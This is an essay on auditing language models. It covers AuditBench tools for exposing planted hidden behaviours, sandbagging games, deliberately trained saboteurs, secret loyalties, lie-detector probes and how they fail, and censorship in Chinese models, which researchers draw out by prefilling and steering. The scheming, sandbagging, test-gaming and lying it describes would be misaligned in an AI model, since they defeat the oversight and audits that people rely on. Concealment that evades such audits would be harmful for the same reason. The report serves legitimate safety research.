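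Extra tools made the agent worse, which is odd because it could have ignored any it didn't need. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool produces good evidence when researchers check its output directly, but doesn't help an agent that has it. Often the agent didn't use the tool: it never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The scaffolded version, which did the same job in bulk, was the best of all the tools.

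Some tools also misled the agent. Models under honesty steering often admitted to misconduct they had not been trained to commit, and the agent wasted its budget following up these false confessions. In other runs, the agent had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. On a model that hard-coded expected test answers, the autoencoder returned a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Despite this strong hint, the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

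The white-box tools did have some successes. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat, 8 with autoencoder features about AI governance, and 14 with the activation oracle. However, scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion, which don't examine the model's internals, each reached 15. No white-box tool helped with the model that praised Anthropic researchers. Scaffolded user sampling, which makes the model write users' messages, exposed this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another, because the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

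### Whether black-box access is enough

In AuditBench, the tools that performed best on average did not use the models' weights, which seems to favour closed developers. But success varied widely with how the models were trained. Scaffolded text completion found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the milder concealment and 82.6% on those with KTO. Its overall rate was 58.0% across four groups of equal size, so its average on the transcript-trained models was only about 31%.

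This is probably because a model trained on documents about its own flaw tends to produce similar documents when it continues raw text. If the flaw had arisen by accident, the training data wouldn't include 40,000 documents describing it. Success averaged 22.2% across the toolkits on the hardest group, transcript-trained models with KTO, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

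The best tools also need more access than an ordinary customer can count on. Sheshadri and colleagues liken plain chat (35.5%) to the access that most commercial programming interfaces provide. The three scaffolded tools need control over the exact text that reaches the model, including the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. Anyone running downloaded weights has that control. The developer of a closed model can refuse it, and has a reason to, because prefilling can also draw out answers that the model would otherwise withhold. But the developer could still give auditors that control without sharing any weights. The AuditBench results therefore support giving auditors a better interface than customers get, and don't show that an ordinary account is enough.

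A newer white-box method has since caught up. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several hundred copies of one base model, each with a known behaviour. They then trained a single small set of extra weights that makes any of those copies describe its own behaviour when asked. In their tests, adding these weights to the AuditBench models, which they had not used in training, raised the agent's success to 59%, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best earlier white-box tool. The 59% is one point above the 58.0% that Sheshadri and colleagues report for scaffolded text completion.

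The adapter also has a high rate of false alarms. When a model has none of the behaviours the adapter was trained to report, the adapter tends to report some anyway. This is a serious weakness when the auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

Auditors who relied on queries have done worse in other auditing games. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could spot models that deliberately underperform on tests, which would hide a dangerous ability. A red team prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 70B, two of which were sandbaggers, and gave some of them distracting habits such as double negatives. After 160 person-hours using queries and probes, the auditors classified one model correctly. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly labelled all three honest models as sandbaggers. The probes correctly flagged a sandbagger, but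 the distracting habits also triggered them.

The auditors then had another 80 person-hours, during which they could train the models, and this time they got two of the five right. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored a sandbagging model's full performance, though it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging. This side effect is acceptable if the auditor only wants to measure a model's capability, not detect sandbagging.

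*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) tested a different flaw and found that black-box audits missed a model's secret loyalty unless the auditors knew whom the model served.

The value of white-box tools seems to depend on whether the model will explain itself truthfully. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a secret rule, such as allowing a risky action only when oversight is low and logging is off. They taught some models to explain the rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation and some to give none. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others. When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they didn't, tools based on gradients improved the predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points, while the logit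 lens and sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such tool can add. Let *D* be the auditor's record of queries and answers, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new case and *Y* the model's decision on it. For an auditor who makes the best possible use of the evidence, the gain in accuracy from adding *W* is at most

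√(½ · *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*)),

where *I* measures how much *W* reveals about the decision to someone who already has the rest. If the queries and the explanation already settle the decision, *I* is zero and looking inside adds nothing. White-box access is therefore worth most for models that conceal things, and those are also the models on which AuditBench's white-box tools did worst.

### From planted flaws to real audits

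AuditBench's investigator was a small model on a short budget. A stronger model might make better use of the white-box tools, or it might learn more from plain conversation and need them less. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence against the first possibility in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. They collected odd behaviours that nobody had planted, such as a coding error caused by misleading names in the code. They gave Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than Haiku 4.5, a transcript of each behaviour and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would alter it. Opus did no better with an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a third activation-reading tool than with the transcript alone.

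The test isn't quite fair to the tools, because anyone who can query the model could answer each question by changing the prompt and rerunning the model. Anthropic mostly uses such tools where no such check exists, for example to judge whether a model believed it had permission to do something. Even so, Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom work at Anthropic, conclude that causal claims based on these tools should count only as suggestive evidence.

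Planted flaws may also be easier to detect than real ones. Fine-tuning on a narrow topic can leave clear traces in a model's activations, which inflates white-box tools' scores just as the invented documents inflate those of text completion. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to plant harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models. Although they adjusted the training so that each quirk showed up about equally often under every method, the white-box tools' success varied widely between methods. It was often lower when they mixed the quirk into a stage of the model's ordinary training, which is closer to how a real flaw would arise. AuditBench's percentages, for either kind of tool, are therefore not reliable forecasts for a commercial model.

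Researchers have had some success finding real flaws by training the model instead of examining it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) reason that a model with a hidden tendency should need less training to show it openly than a model without it. They fine-tune the model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while letting only a small share of the trainable weights change.

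Kane and colleagues tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Training 5% of those weights produced 64% of the effect of training all of them. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier search had not found in the model. An auditor using this method has to suspect the right behaviour but doesn't have to know what triggers it. The researchers have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. They note that a developer could offer it through a fine-tuning interface, so the auditor would not need a copy of the weights.

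Anthropic has tested its own audit on closed models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor who reviewed the results correctly identified all five models within two hours. The automated summaries and scores alone exposed only one saboteur, because the most incriminating transcripts from the other two were hard to find among thousands that showed milder misbehaviour. The auditor succeeded without reading the models' activations. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their aims, and some wrote in their reasoning that they meant to sabotage Anthropic, so the same audit may miss a model that conceals its intentions.

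### Open models as research material

Outsiders can't rerun the saboteur test because Anthropic hasn't released the models. Nearly all the other experiments used models that anyone can download, chiefly Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo. Sheshadri and colleagues released their 56 models along with versions built on Qwen. Shenoy and colleagues tested their own adapters on the 56 models two months later, and Kane and colleagues used seven of the Qwen versions. Szablewski and colleagues needed more than weights, because they had to rerun one stage of OLMo's training on altered data to mix a quirk into ordinary training. They could do this only because OLMo is fully open.

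Open weights helped these experiments because the researchers needed a capable model that they could alter, damage and pass on to others. They were not checking whether a particular product, such as Llama 3.3, is safe to use. A handful of good open models can meet this need for the whole field, and developers have so far released them voluntarily, so the experiments add little to the argument for compulsory openness unless developers stop doing so. The argument would be stronger if methods developed on small open models turned out not to work on the largest closed ones. Most of the open models in these experiments had 70 billion weights or fewer, so the results may not carry over to larger models.

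## How much access three kinds of audit need

When a developer won't let an auditor look inside a model, the auditor can sometimes compensate by asking more questions or analysing the answers more thoroughly. AuditBench gave its agent the same budget whatever tools the agent had, so its results can't show how far this approach works. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied access, queries and computing power together in three audits. The results support starting with queries in one of the three audits. Cen also co-wrote the case for that approach.

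### How the experiment works

Goyal and colleagues use a small neural network to stand in for the auditor. They call this network a probe, even when it receives only the model's answers and no activations. They train it on cases where they know the right verdict and test it on new ones.

At the lowest level of access, the auditor sees only the model's answer. The next level adds the score or probabilities behind the answer, and further levels add the activations of the hidden layers (the stages of computation between input and output), starting with the layer nearest the output. Data is the number of queries or recorded conversations the auditor has. Compute is the number of adjustable weights in the probe.

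Goyal and colleagues train a probe for each combination of the three, repeating the training 64 times with different random choices, and measure how well it performs. They then draw curves through the combinations that perform equally well. If the same curve passes through "one layer, few queries" and "no layers, many queries", an auditor can use more queries in place of access to a layer. If extra queries never lead to a better curve, they can't replace that access.

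The fairness audit uses mean absolute error, the average size of the auditor's errors regardless of direction. An auditor who estimates gaps of 12 and 16 percentage points when the true gaps are 10 and 20 has made errors of 2 and 4 points, so the mean absolute error is 3 points, or 0.03. The other two audits use AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

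Each result is a minimum, because a cleverer method might get more out of the same resources.

### Fairness gaps

For the first audit, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on invented data. Each classifier made a yes-or-no decision from five numbers, one of which gave the person's group. The training penalised some classifiers for treating the groups differently and rewarded others for it, which produced a wide range of gaps between the groups. The probe had to estimate a classifier's gap using 4 to 100 queries.

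More access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 once the probe had at least 10,000 weights. This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's answers, so the auditor can estimate it from the answers alone.

The main obstacle is random error in small samples. If an auditor submits 50 applications from each group to a hiring tool that selects about half of them, the measured gap in selection rates will differ from the true gap by about 8 percentage points on average. That is far too inaccurate to enforce the five-point limit in Cen and Alur's example. With 5,000 applications from each group, the average error is below one point. A regulator of hiring tools should therefore care much more about how many queries auditors may make than about whether they can see activations.

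### Substituted answers

A dishonest developer could pass an audit by reporting the model's answer to a different input. If a lender's model rejects an applicant, for example, the lender could report the answer for a similar applicant whom the model accepts. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with another 1,500 small classifiers. For each query, they found a nearby input that produced the opposite answer with about the same confidence, then tested whether the probe could distinguish the substituted answers from the honest ones.

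With answers alone, AUROC stayed at about 0.50 however many queries the auditor made, because a yes or no contains no information about the input that produced it. Averaged over all query numbers and probe sizes, adding the score behind the answer raised AUROC by 0.08. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by a further 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05, probably because that layer retains details that later layers discard. The resulting average of about 0.69 includes some runs with only one query per model, which is too few to work. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but larger probes rarely helped.

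These figures depend on how carefully the developer cheats. When Goyal and colleagues tried substitutes without matching the confidence, most were borderline cases with scores near zero, and the score alone exposed nearly all of them. A more determined developer might also send false activations, which Goyal and colleagues expect to be harder than changing an answer but didn't test.

An auditor with a copy of the weights can do a much simpler check by running the query and comparing the answers. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) adapted this idea to companies that host open-weight language models and might save money by secretly sending some requests to a cheaper model. The auditor collects the host's replies and uses the published weights of the advertised model to calculate how surprising each reply would be if that model had written it. Honest hosts use different settings, so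 the method first adjusts for shifts that affect all the replies, then counts the replies that still look unusual.

With 200 requests, *API-TAIL* caught hosts that replaced 10% of replies at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. It wrongly flagged each of 26 honest hosts at most 7% of the time. In one of the harder settings, the substitute was the previous version of the same model, and doubling the requests to 400 raised detection from 33% to 62%. In another, that older version ran on its developer's own platform, and the method caught nothing with either 200 or 400 requests. Extra queries could often make up for not seeing inside the host's system, but only because the auditor had the advertised model's weights. Publishing the weights lets every customer run this check, but it also lets many independent hosts serve the model, which creates the need for the check.

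### Lies by language models

The third audit used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. The conversations came from Liars' Bench, an existing collection of honest and dishonest replies. A user asks whether a simple statement is true, such as that Bishkek is the name of a city. Separate instructions tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. When told to deceive, Llama replied that Bishkek was a traditional Kyrgyz cuisine. This counts as a lie because Llama answers correctly when it isn't told to deceive. The probe receives the question and the reply but not the instructions.

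The table gives the average AUROC over the four models for the largest probe.

| Conversations | Reply text | Text and probabilities | Plus one hidden layer | Plus six hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 560 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 3,000 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

With the text and probabilities of the replies in 100 conversations, the probe scores 0.73, meaning that it ranks about 27 in every 100 pairs of lies and honest replies the wrong way round. Increasing the sample to 3,000 conversations raises the score to 0.90. Keeping the original 100 but adding the activations of one layer near the output raises it to 0.92, so adding one layer helps slightly more than collecting thirty times as many conversations. With both the 3,000 conversations and that layer's activations, the score is 0.98. Adding the other five layers raises the score by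 only about 0.01.

How well extra conversations make up for a lack of access to hidden layers differs greatly between models. For Mistral, 3,000 conversations without hidden layers (0.88) beat 100 conversations with one layer (0.85). The two options tied at 0.93 for Gemma. Access to the layer was slightly better for Llama and far better for Qwen (0.98 against 0.88). A regulator who relied on the Gemma result would badly underestimate what an auditor of Qwen loses without access to hidden layers.

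The experiment probably also understates how much data and text help. The 3,000 conversations cover only about 300 different statements, so much of the extra data repeats the same facts. The probe receives the text as a compressed word count, without the word order, and has no geographical facts to check it against. The lies in this set are false answers about checkable facts, so a competent fact-checker would probably match the best probes without seeing any activations. For example, an auditor who looked up Bishkek would catch Llama's lie from the reply alone. Inside access matters more for lies that nobody can look up, such as a model's denial that it knows something.

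### Unfamiliar kinds of lie

Goyal and colleagues then tried the same probes, without retraining them, on three other kinds of lie. In the first, a user states a harmful purpose and asks whether the model knows the answer to a dangerous question, and the model falsely says no. In the second, a user with a similar purpose demands the answer as a single letter, and the model gives a letter it doesn't believe is right. In the third, the model misdescribes its own character, for instance by claiming to be selfish.

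With 3,000 conversations and all six layers, average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar lies to 0.67 on the unfamiliar ones. The Qwen probe still scored 0.87 on false denials of knowledge. On the single-letter lies, the Llama and Mistral probes scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than chance.

More access sometimes lowered the probe's score. On Llama's single-letter lies, it scored 0.41 with the text, 0.57 with the probabilities added and 0.49 with all the layers. Whenever the probe could see hidden layers, training it on more conversations also lowered its average score on unfamiliar lies, by up to 0.03.

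Goyal and colleagues suspect overfitting, in which a probe learns peculiarities of its training examples that don't hold elsewhere. They summarise the probabilities in only eight numbers, which leaves little room for overfitting, but each layer supplies 256. The model was also told to lie in every training example of a lie. The probe isn't given that instruction, but the model is, so the model's activations may show that it is following the instruction. A probe that has learned to detect this will do very well on instructed lies but fail when a model lies without being told to.

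Other researchers have found the same weakness. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes and found that many tracked whether the model was following instructions, or how likely its reply was, instead of whether the reply was true. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. They scored lie detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared. Detectors that used activations or probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt told the model to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the models trained to lie.

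A judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained liars. Cooney and colleagues caution that this score partly reflects their choice of models, because they had used the same reasoning to confirm what each model believed. Still, a developer can show auditors a model's reasoning without giving them its weights or activations.

The probes' failure on unfamiliar lies may be fixable. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained more elaborate probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 varied sources and found that they also worked on new kinds of lie. This suggests that the variety of the examples matters as well as their number.

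### What a disclosure rule could ask for

A law that set one level of access for every audit would give fairness auditors more than they need and might give too little to auditors who suspect substituted answers. Goyal and colleagues propose that rules specify access, data and compute together for each purpose. A company that refuses to reveal activations could then offer more queries instead, if queries help with that audit. Rules would also need to set a minimum level of access, since the outsiders who investigated a breach by OpenAI's agents could not query the main model involved.

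The European code of practice leaves "appropriate" access undefined. Charnock and colleagues suggest defining it with three levels, the middle of which can include activations. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes a working service that runs researchers' code inside a model on shared servers, so they can read or change activations without storing the model themselves. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European counterpart. NDIF serves open-weight models, so it shows that the interface works but not that a developer of closed models would trust it with an unreleased model.

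For lie detection, the developer would have to provide very little data. Goyal and colleagues averaged a layer's activations over each reply and compressed them to 256 numbers, from 8,192 for Llama and Qwen. With simple probes, the compression lowered AUROC by at most about 0.02 at the first hidden layer. A developer could do the compression itself to hide the layer's width, a design detail it may want to protect. It should be more careful with activations from customers' conversations, because Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, reconstructed short prompts from the last-layer activations of GPT-2, a small older model.

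The auditor would still have to trust that the numbers were genuine. One possible remedy is a secure enclave, hardware that encrypts whatever it is processing and signs a record of the software it runs. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) used one to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed Google model. Google kept its weights secret from the evaluators, who kept their questions secret from Google, and the enclave released only aggregate results. An auditor's probe could in principle run in the same enclave, but the pilot used only test questions. The signed record also doesn't prove that the model in the enclave is the one customers use.

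None of this requires a developer to publish weights. But Goyal and colleagues tested only what auditors can learn by reading a model's internals, so their results can't show what an auditor loses without gradients, steering, fine-tuning or access to the full weights.

Unlike AuditBench's agent, their auditors also knew exactly what to look for and had labelled examples of it. Serving one layer is therefore most promising for narrow questions that auditors ask repeatedly, once someone has shown that the probe works on the model being audited. To show that for a closed model, a researcher would need every level of access being compared. Goyal and colleagues could make the comparison because all four of their large language models had published weights.

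## Censorship in Chinese open-weight models and the limits of weights alone

Political censorship in Chinese models is a real flaw rather than one planted for a test. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains that Chinese rules require companies that offer generative AI to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. Chinese developers therefore have little reason to invite outsiders to investigate their censorship, but outsiders could do so anyway because DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models) and others had published their weights.

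### Measuring censorship with questions

Most measurements of censorship required only asking the models questions and reading their answers. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked models from inside and outside China 145 political questions in Chinese. BaiChuan refused about 60% of them, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%, while GPT-4o refused none. The gap was smaller on less sensitive questions, so Pan and Xu conclude that differences in technology and markets can't fully explain it.

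The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, measured how often models repeat Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives as American models. DeepSeek V3.1 did so in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. In December, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* used a larger set of questions and found that the Moonshot model agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English.

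CAISI has a stake in the results. Its tasks include assessing "adversary" AI, and the US commerce secretary presented the DeepSeek results as a reason not to rely on foreign models. But anyone can repeat this kind of test on the published models, and academic researchers have also found heavy censorship. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) had people classify answers to accusatory and provocative questions in Chinese, and they labelled 78% of the answers from one small DeepSeek model as propaganda.

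| Source | What the test counted | DeepSeek's result in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and Xu | Refusals | About 36% |
| TechRepublic, on CAISI's first evaluation | Answers repeating misleading talking points | 12% (V3.1) |
| NIST, on CAISI's second evaluation | Share of talking points the model agreed with | About 26% (R1-0528) |
| Frank | Answers framed as propaganda | 78% (a 7-billion-weight version of R1) |

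The figures differ so much partly because a model can censor by refusing questions or by answering with talking points, and a test for one can miss the other. In Frank's tests, Qwen3-8B, released in April 2025, refused 4 of 16 sensitive questions in Chinese. Two Qwen3.5 models from February 2026 refused none, but an AI judge gave their answers the maximum score for propaganda, so an auditor who counted only refusals would have missed the censorship.

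Sixteen questions is a small sample, and small samples can be badly misleading. In Frank's first screening, with eight questions per model, Moonshot's Kimi K2 censored questions about China 88 percentage points more often than matching questions about the West. With 32 questions, the gap was 9 points.

Liu and colleagues used queries to find out what sets off a refusal. They gave ten models the same political request, with the setting changed between China, a foreign democracy and an invented country. The Chinese models refused much more often when the setting was China. They were also more likely to refuse requests to organise people, even for a peaceful rally in support of the government. This fits earlier research on Chinese censors, who often tolerate criticism but suppress material that could help people act together.

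Researchers have used the same approach on closed American models. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that Meta's independent Oversight Board tested ten commercial models. On average, the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism about countries that restrict speech and 14% of those about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and fulfilled all five about Donald Trump. So auditors don't need published weights to find political censorship, at least when they already know which subjects to test.

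### Separating the model from the app

DeepSeek's official app has filters that interrupt or overwrite answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). Published weights let researchers run the model without the app and see which refusals come from the model itself.

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) studied censorship in DeepSeek's R1. The researchers took sensitive topics from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet and gathered questions about them from GPT-4o, Twitter and Reddit. They discarded any question that one of three American models treated as unsafe. This was necessary because OpenAI's o3-mini-high had blocked about 83% of an existing set of China-related prompts, many of which asked for something harmful.

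R1 censored about 10,030 of the remaining questions. The censorship persisted in copies run on users' own machines, so it must be in the weights. R1 gave a scripted answer favourable to China to 97% of the censored questions and refused to answer the rest, in both cases skipping the written reasoning it normally produces first. In other cases, R1 reasons about the subject but leaves it out of its answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared R1's reasoning with its final answers on 99 heavily censored topics, and for nearly all of them the reasoning contained more of the relevant keywords. That comparison requires only that the developer let users see the reasoning.

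Researchers in these studies chose the topics themselves. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) instead tried to get the model to list them. They prefilled its answer with words such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes". For each topic it listed, they had it write six requests for help and then respond to them. If it refused at least half, they recorded the topic as forbidden and used it to prompt another list.

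Rager and colleagues measured how much this method misses by testing it on Tulu-3-8B, whose forbidden topics were already known because its developers had published its safety training data. The method found 83% of the 36 topics in that data, only slightly more than the 77% they found by asking the model directly. On DeepSeek-R1-70B, however, it found a range of topics sensitive to the CCP that direct questions had missed. The method doesn't require the weights, but it does require control over the start of the model's answer. Anthropic's interface allowed that for Claude 3.5 Haiku, while OpenAI, Google and xAI did not offer it.

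Rager and colleagues also found that one attempt to remove the censorship had failed. Perplexity, an AI search company, had fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-70B to remove it, and a fixed set of test questions had shown no problem. But Perplexity was serving customers a compressed version, with each weight rounded to 8 bits, which refused ten groups of political topics that the uncompressed model did not refuse. Perplexity fixed the problem by April 2025. An accurate audit of published weights may therefore not describe the model that customers use.

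### Drawing out what a model conceals

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, noticed that Qwen3 models usually gave false answers about subjects such as the treatment of Uyghurs but occasionally answered correctly. They concluded from the correct answers that the models contained the correct information and had learned to suppress it. They could therefore use the models to test auditing methods on a flaw that came from a developer's ordinary training.

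The researchers chose 90 questions on 12 censored subjects, collected more than 1,500 relevant facts from GPT-4.1-mini, and checked those facts with a Google model. They then tried to get two Qwen3 models to state the facts.

| Method | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Show the model 16 questions with truthful answers before asking | Ordinary queries | Consistently effective |
| Write the start of the model's answer | Control over the exact text | More true facts |
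| Have the model continue a document, without the chat format | Control over the exact text | Among the most effective |
| Have the model write the user's message | Control over the exact text | Worse than simply asking |
| Fine-tune on honest answers about unrelated subjects | Weights or a fine-tuning interface | Best on the smaller model |
| Read features with a sparse autoencoder | Activations | No evidence that it helped |

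Fine-tuning raised the share of facts that the smaller model revealed over ten answers from 26% to 73%. The training examples didn't mention the censored subjects, so the facts must already have been in the model's weights. For the document method, Casademunt and colleagues wrote a transcript in which a "censored Chinese AI" dodges a question and an analyst introduces the reply of an "Unbiased AI". The model then wrote that reply, often including facts it normally left out.

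The example questions and the document method also worked on three much larger models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. No method removed every falsehood from any model. The ranking of methods differs from AuditBench's, where making the model write the user's message was one of the best ways to expose planted behaviours. Auditors may therefore choose the wrong tools for finding real flaws if they rely on tests with planted ones.

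Detecting the false answers was easier than preventing them. When Casademunt and colleagues showed a censored model its own answer as if another model had written it, it judged the answer's accuracy almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini did. Probes on activations did about as well for the smaller Qwen3 model and worse for the larger one, but took less compute to run.

A developer could support every method except fine-tuning and the interpretability tools through a good text interface, but DeepSeek and Alibaba had little reason to offer one to researchers studying censorship.

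### Removing the censorship

Anyone with a copy of the weights can try to remove the censorship. Frank did this by editing activations. For each model, Frank took the average activations on 24 politically sensitive questions and on 24 matching ordinary ones, and subtracted one from the other. The difference gives a direction *v*, scaled to length 1, that separates the two kinds of question. While the model ran, Frank changed its activations *h* at a chosen layer to

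*h*′ = *h* − α(*h* · *v*)*v*.

The term *h* · *v* measures how far the activations point in the sensitive direction. Setting α to 1 would subtract exactly that much, but most refusals in Qwen3-8B persisted at α = 2. They stopped at 8, and at 20 the text began to lose coherence.

After the edit, Qwen3-8B stopped refusing, but only 1% of its answers were accurate and 39% described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. The edit had apparently removed knowledge of the subject along with the censorship. Frank reports that the method worked on three other models, but the number of accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32, and the models had already given most of those 17 before the edit.

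A model distilled from a censored one may also not inherit all of its censorship. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes an experiment by CTGT, a San Francisco company that sells distilled models. CTGT trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. When asked about Uyghur detention camps, the DeepSeek model denied that there was evidence for them, while the new model said that there was. CTGT tested only this pair of models, on 152 pairs of questions, and doesn't know why the censorship didn't carry over.

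An older case, DeepSeek-R1-70B, is less encouraging. DeepSeek made this model by training a Llama model on R1's outputs. Casademunt and colleagues left it out of their experiments because it told far fewer falsehoods than R1, but Rager and colleagues found many forbidden political topics in it. Distillation into an uncensored model seems to weaken censorship without reliably removing it. A company that plans to use a "decensored" model should search that exact version for forbidden topics, as Rager and colleagues did.

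### What explainability tools leave unexplained

Researchers who can read every activation may still fail to explain a model's behaviour. Frank trained probes to distinguish politically sensitive questions from ordinary ones, and they scored 100% on nine models. The probes also scored 100% on food and technology, and even on questions Frank had labelled at random, so the score alone doesn't show that they had found anything specific to censorship. Each probe on Qwen3-8B had 4,096 adjustable numbers and only 48 examples to fit, so it could separate any two groups.

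A better test is to train the probe without one subject, such as Tibet, and see whether it still classifies that subject as sensitive. Probes scored 94% to 100% on this test, so the models represent political sensitivity in general. Yet Yi-1.5-9B, another Chinese model, detected sensitive questions but never refused one in English.

Frank also compared the direction for political questions with the direction for harmful requests, to see whether the models handle both in the same way. An estimate from eight pairs of harmful and harmless prompts suggested that the two directions were closely aligned in Yi-1.5-9B, with a cosine of 0.83 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). With 120 pairs, the cosine was only 0.06. The political direction from Qwen3-8B had no clear effect on GLM-4-9B, a model from another Chinese developer. An auditor would therefore have to build and check such an explanation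 separately for each model.

Examining a model's internals can still reveal some things that its outputs don't. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a police method in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among false ones and looks for a reaction. Dingeto gave models several possible answers and used their activations to identify which one they recognised. Across eight models, balanced accuracy was 0.70 to 0.87, against 0.25 for guessing. Recognition stayed high when a model hid an answer it knew, and fell when researchers had erased the knowledge. The method could help an auditor distinguish a model that conceals dangerous knowledge from one that lacks it, but only if the auditor thinks to ask about that knowledge.

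That is also why auditors can miss behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, or trigger. GLM-Z1-9B answered all 32 of Frank's sensitive questions in English but refused some of the same subjects in Chinese, so an audit in English would have found no refusals. Language is an easy trigger to guess, but a trigger could also be a rare phrase or a person's name. Auditors who didn't know whom the model served failed to find the secret loyalty that Lamerton and Roger had planted in it. Albergotti reports that American officials fear hidden backdoors in Chinese models, but that nobody has produced solid evidence of any. That lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because a well-chosen trigger is so hard to find.

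### Why a behaviour arose

The published weights of R1 show that it censors, but not what DeepSeek trained it on. R1's scripted answers look deliberate, but other refusals might be side effects of its training data. Rager and colleagues write that distinguishing deliberate censorship from such side effects requires access to the data. Liu and colleagues likewise can't say whether regulation, training data or some other choice by the developer produced the pattern they found. DeepSeek describes its training data only in general terms. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the company says it trained DeepSeek-V3-Base on web pages and e-books.

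Researchers can make more progress when training data is open. For *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for passages that match Chinese state-coordinated media. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of those in Chinese. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

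To test whether this material could change a model, they trained Llama 2 13B further on it. After only 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of the new version's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original's. This is causal evidence, because the two versions differed only in the added training. The experiment required both open weights and open data.

Waight and colleagues could not repeat the experiment on closed commercial models. They showed that these models could complete 3% to 10% of distinctive state-media phrases. Human raters also found the models' Chinese answers more favourable than their English ones in 75% of comparisons. Messing, a member of the team, later found that newer models complete substantially more of the phrases. The results suggest that commercial models learned from state media, but they don't show how much of the bias came from it.

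### How OLMoTrace matches an answer to its training data

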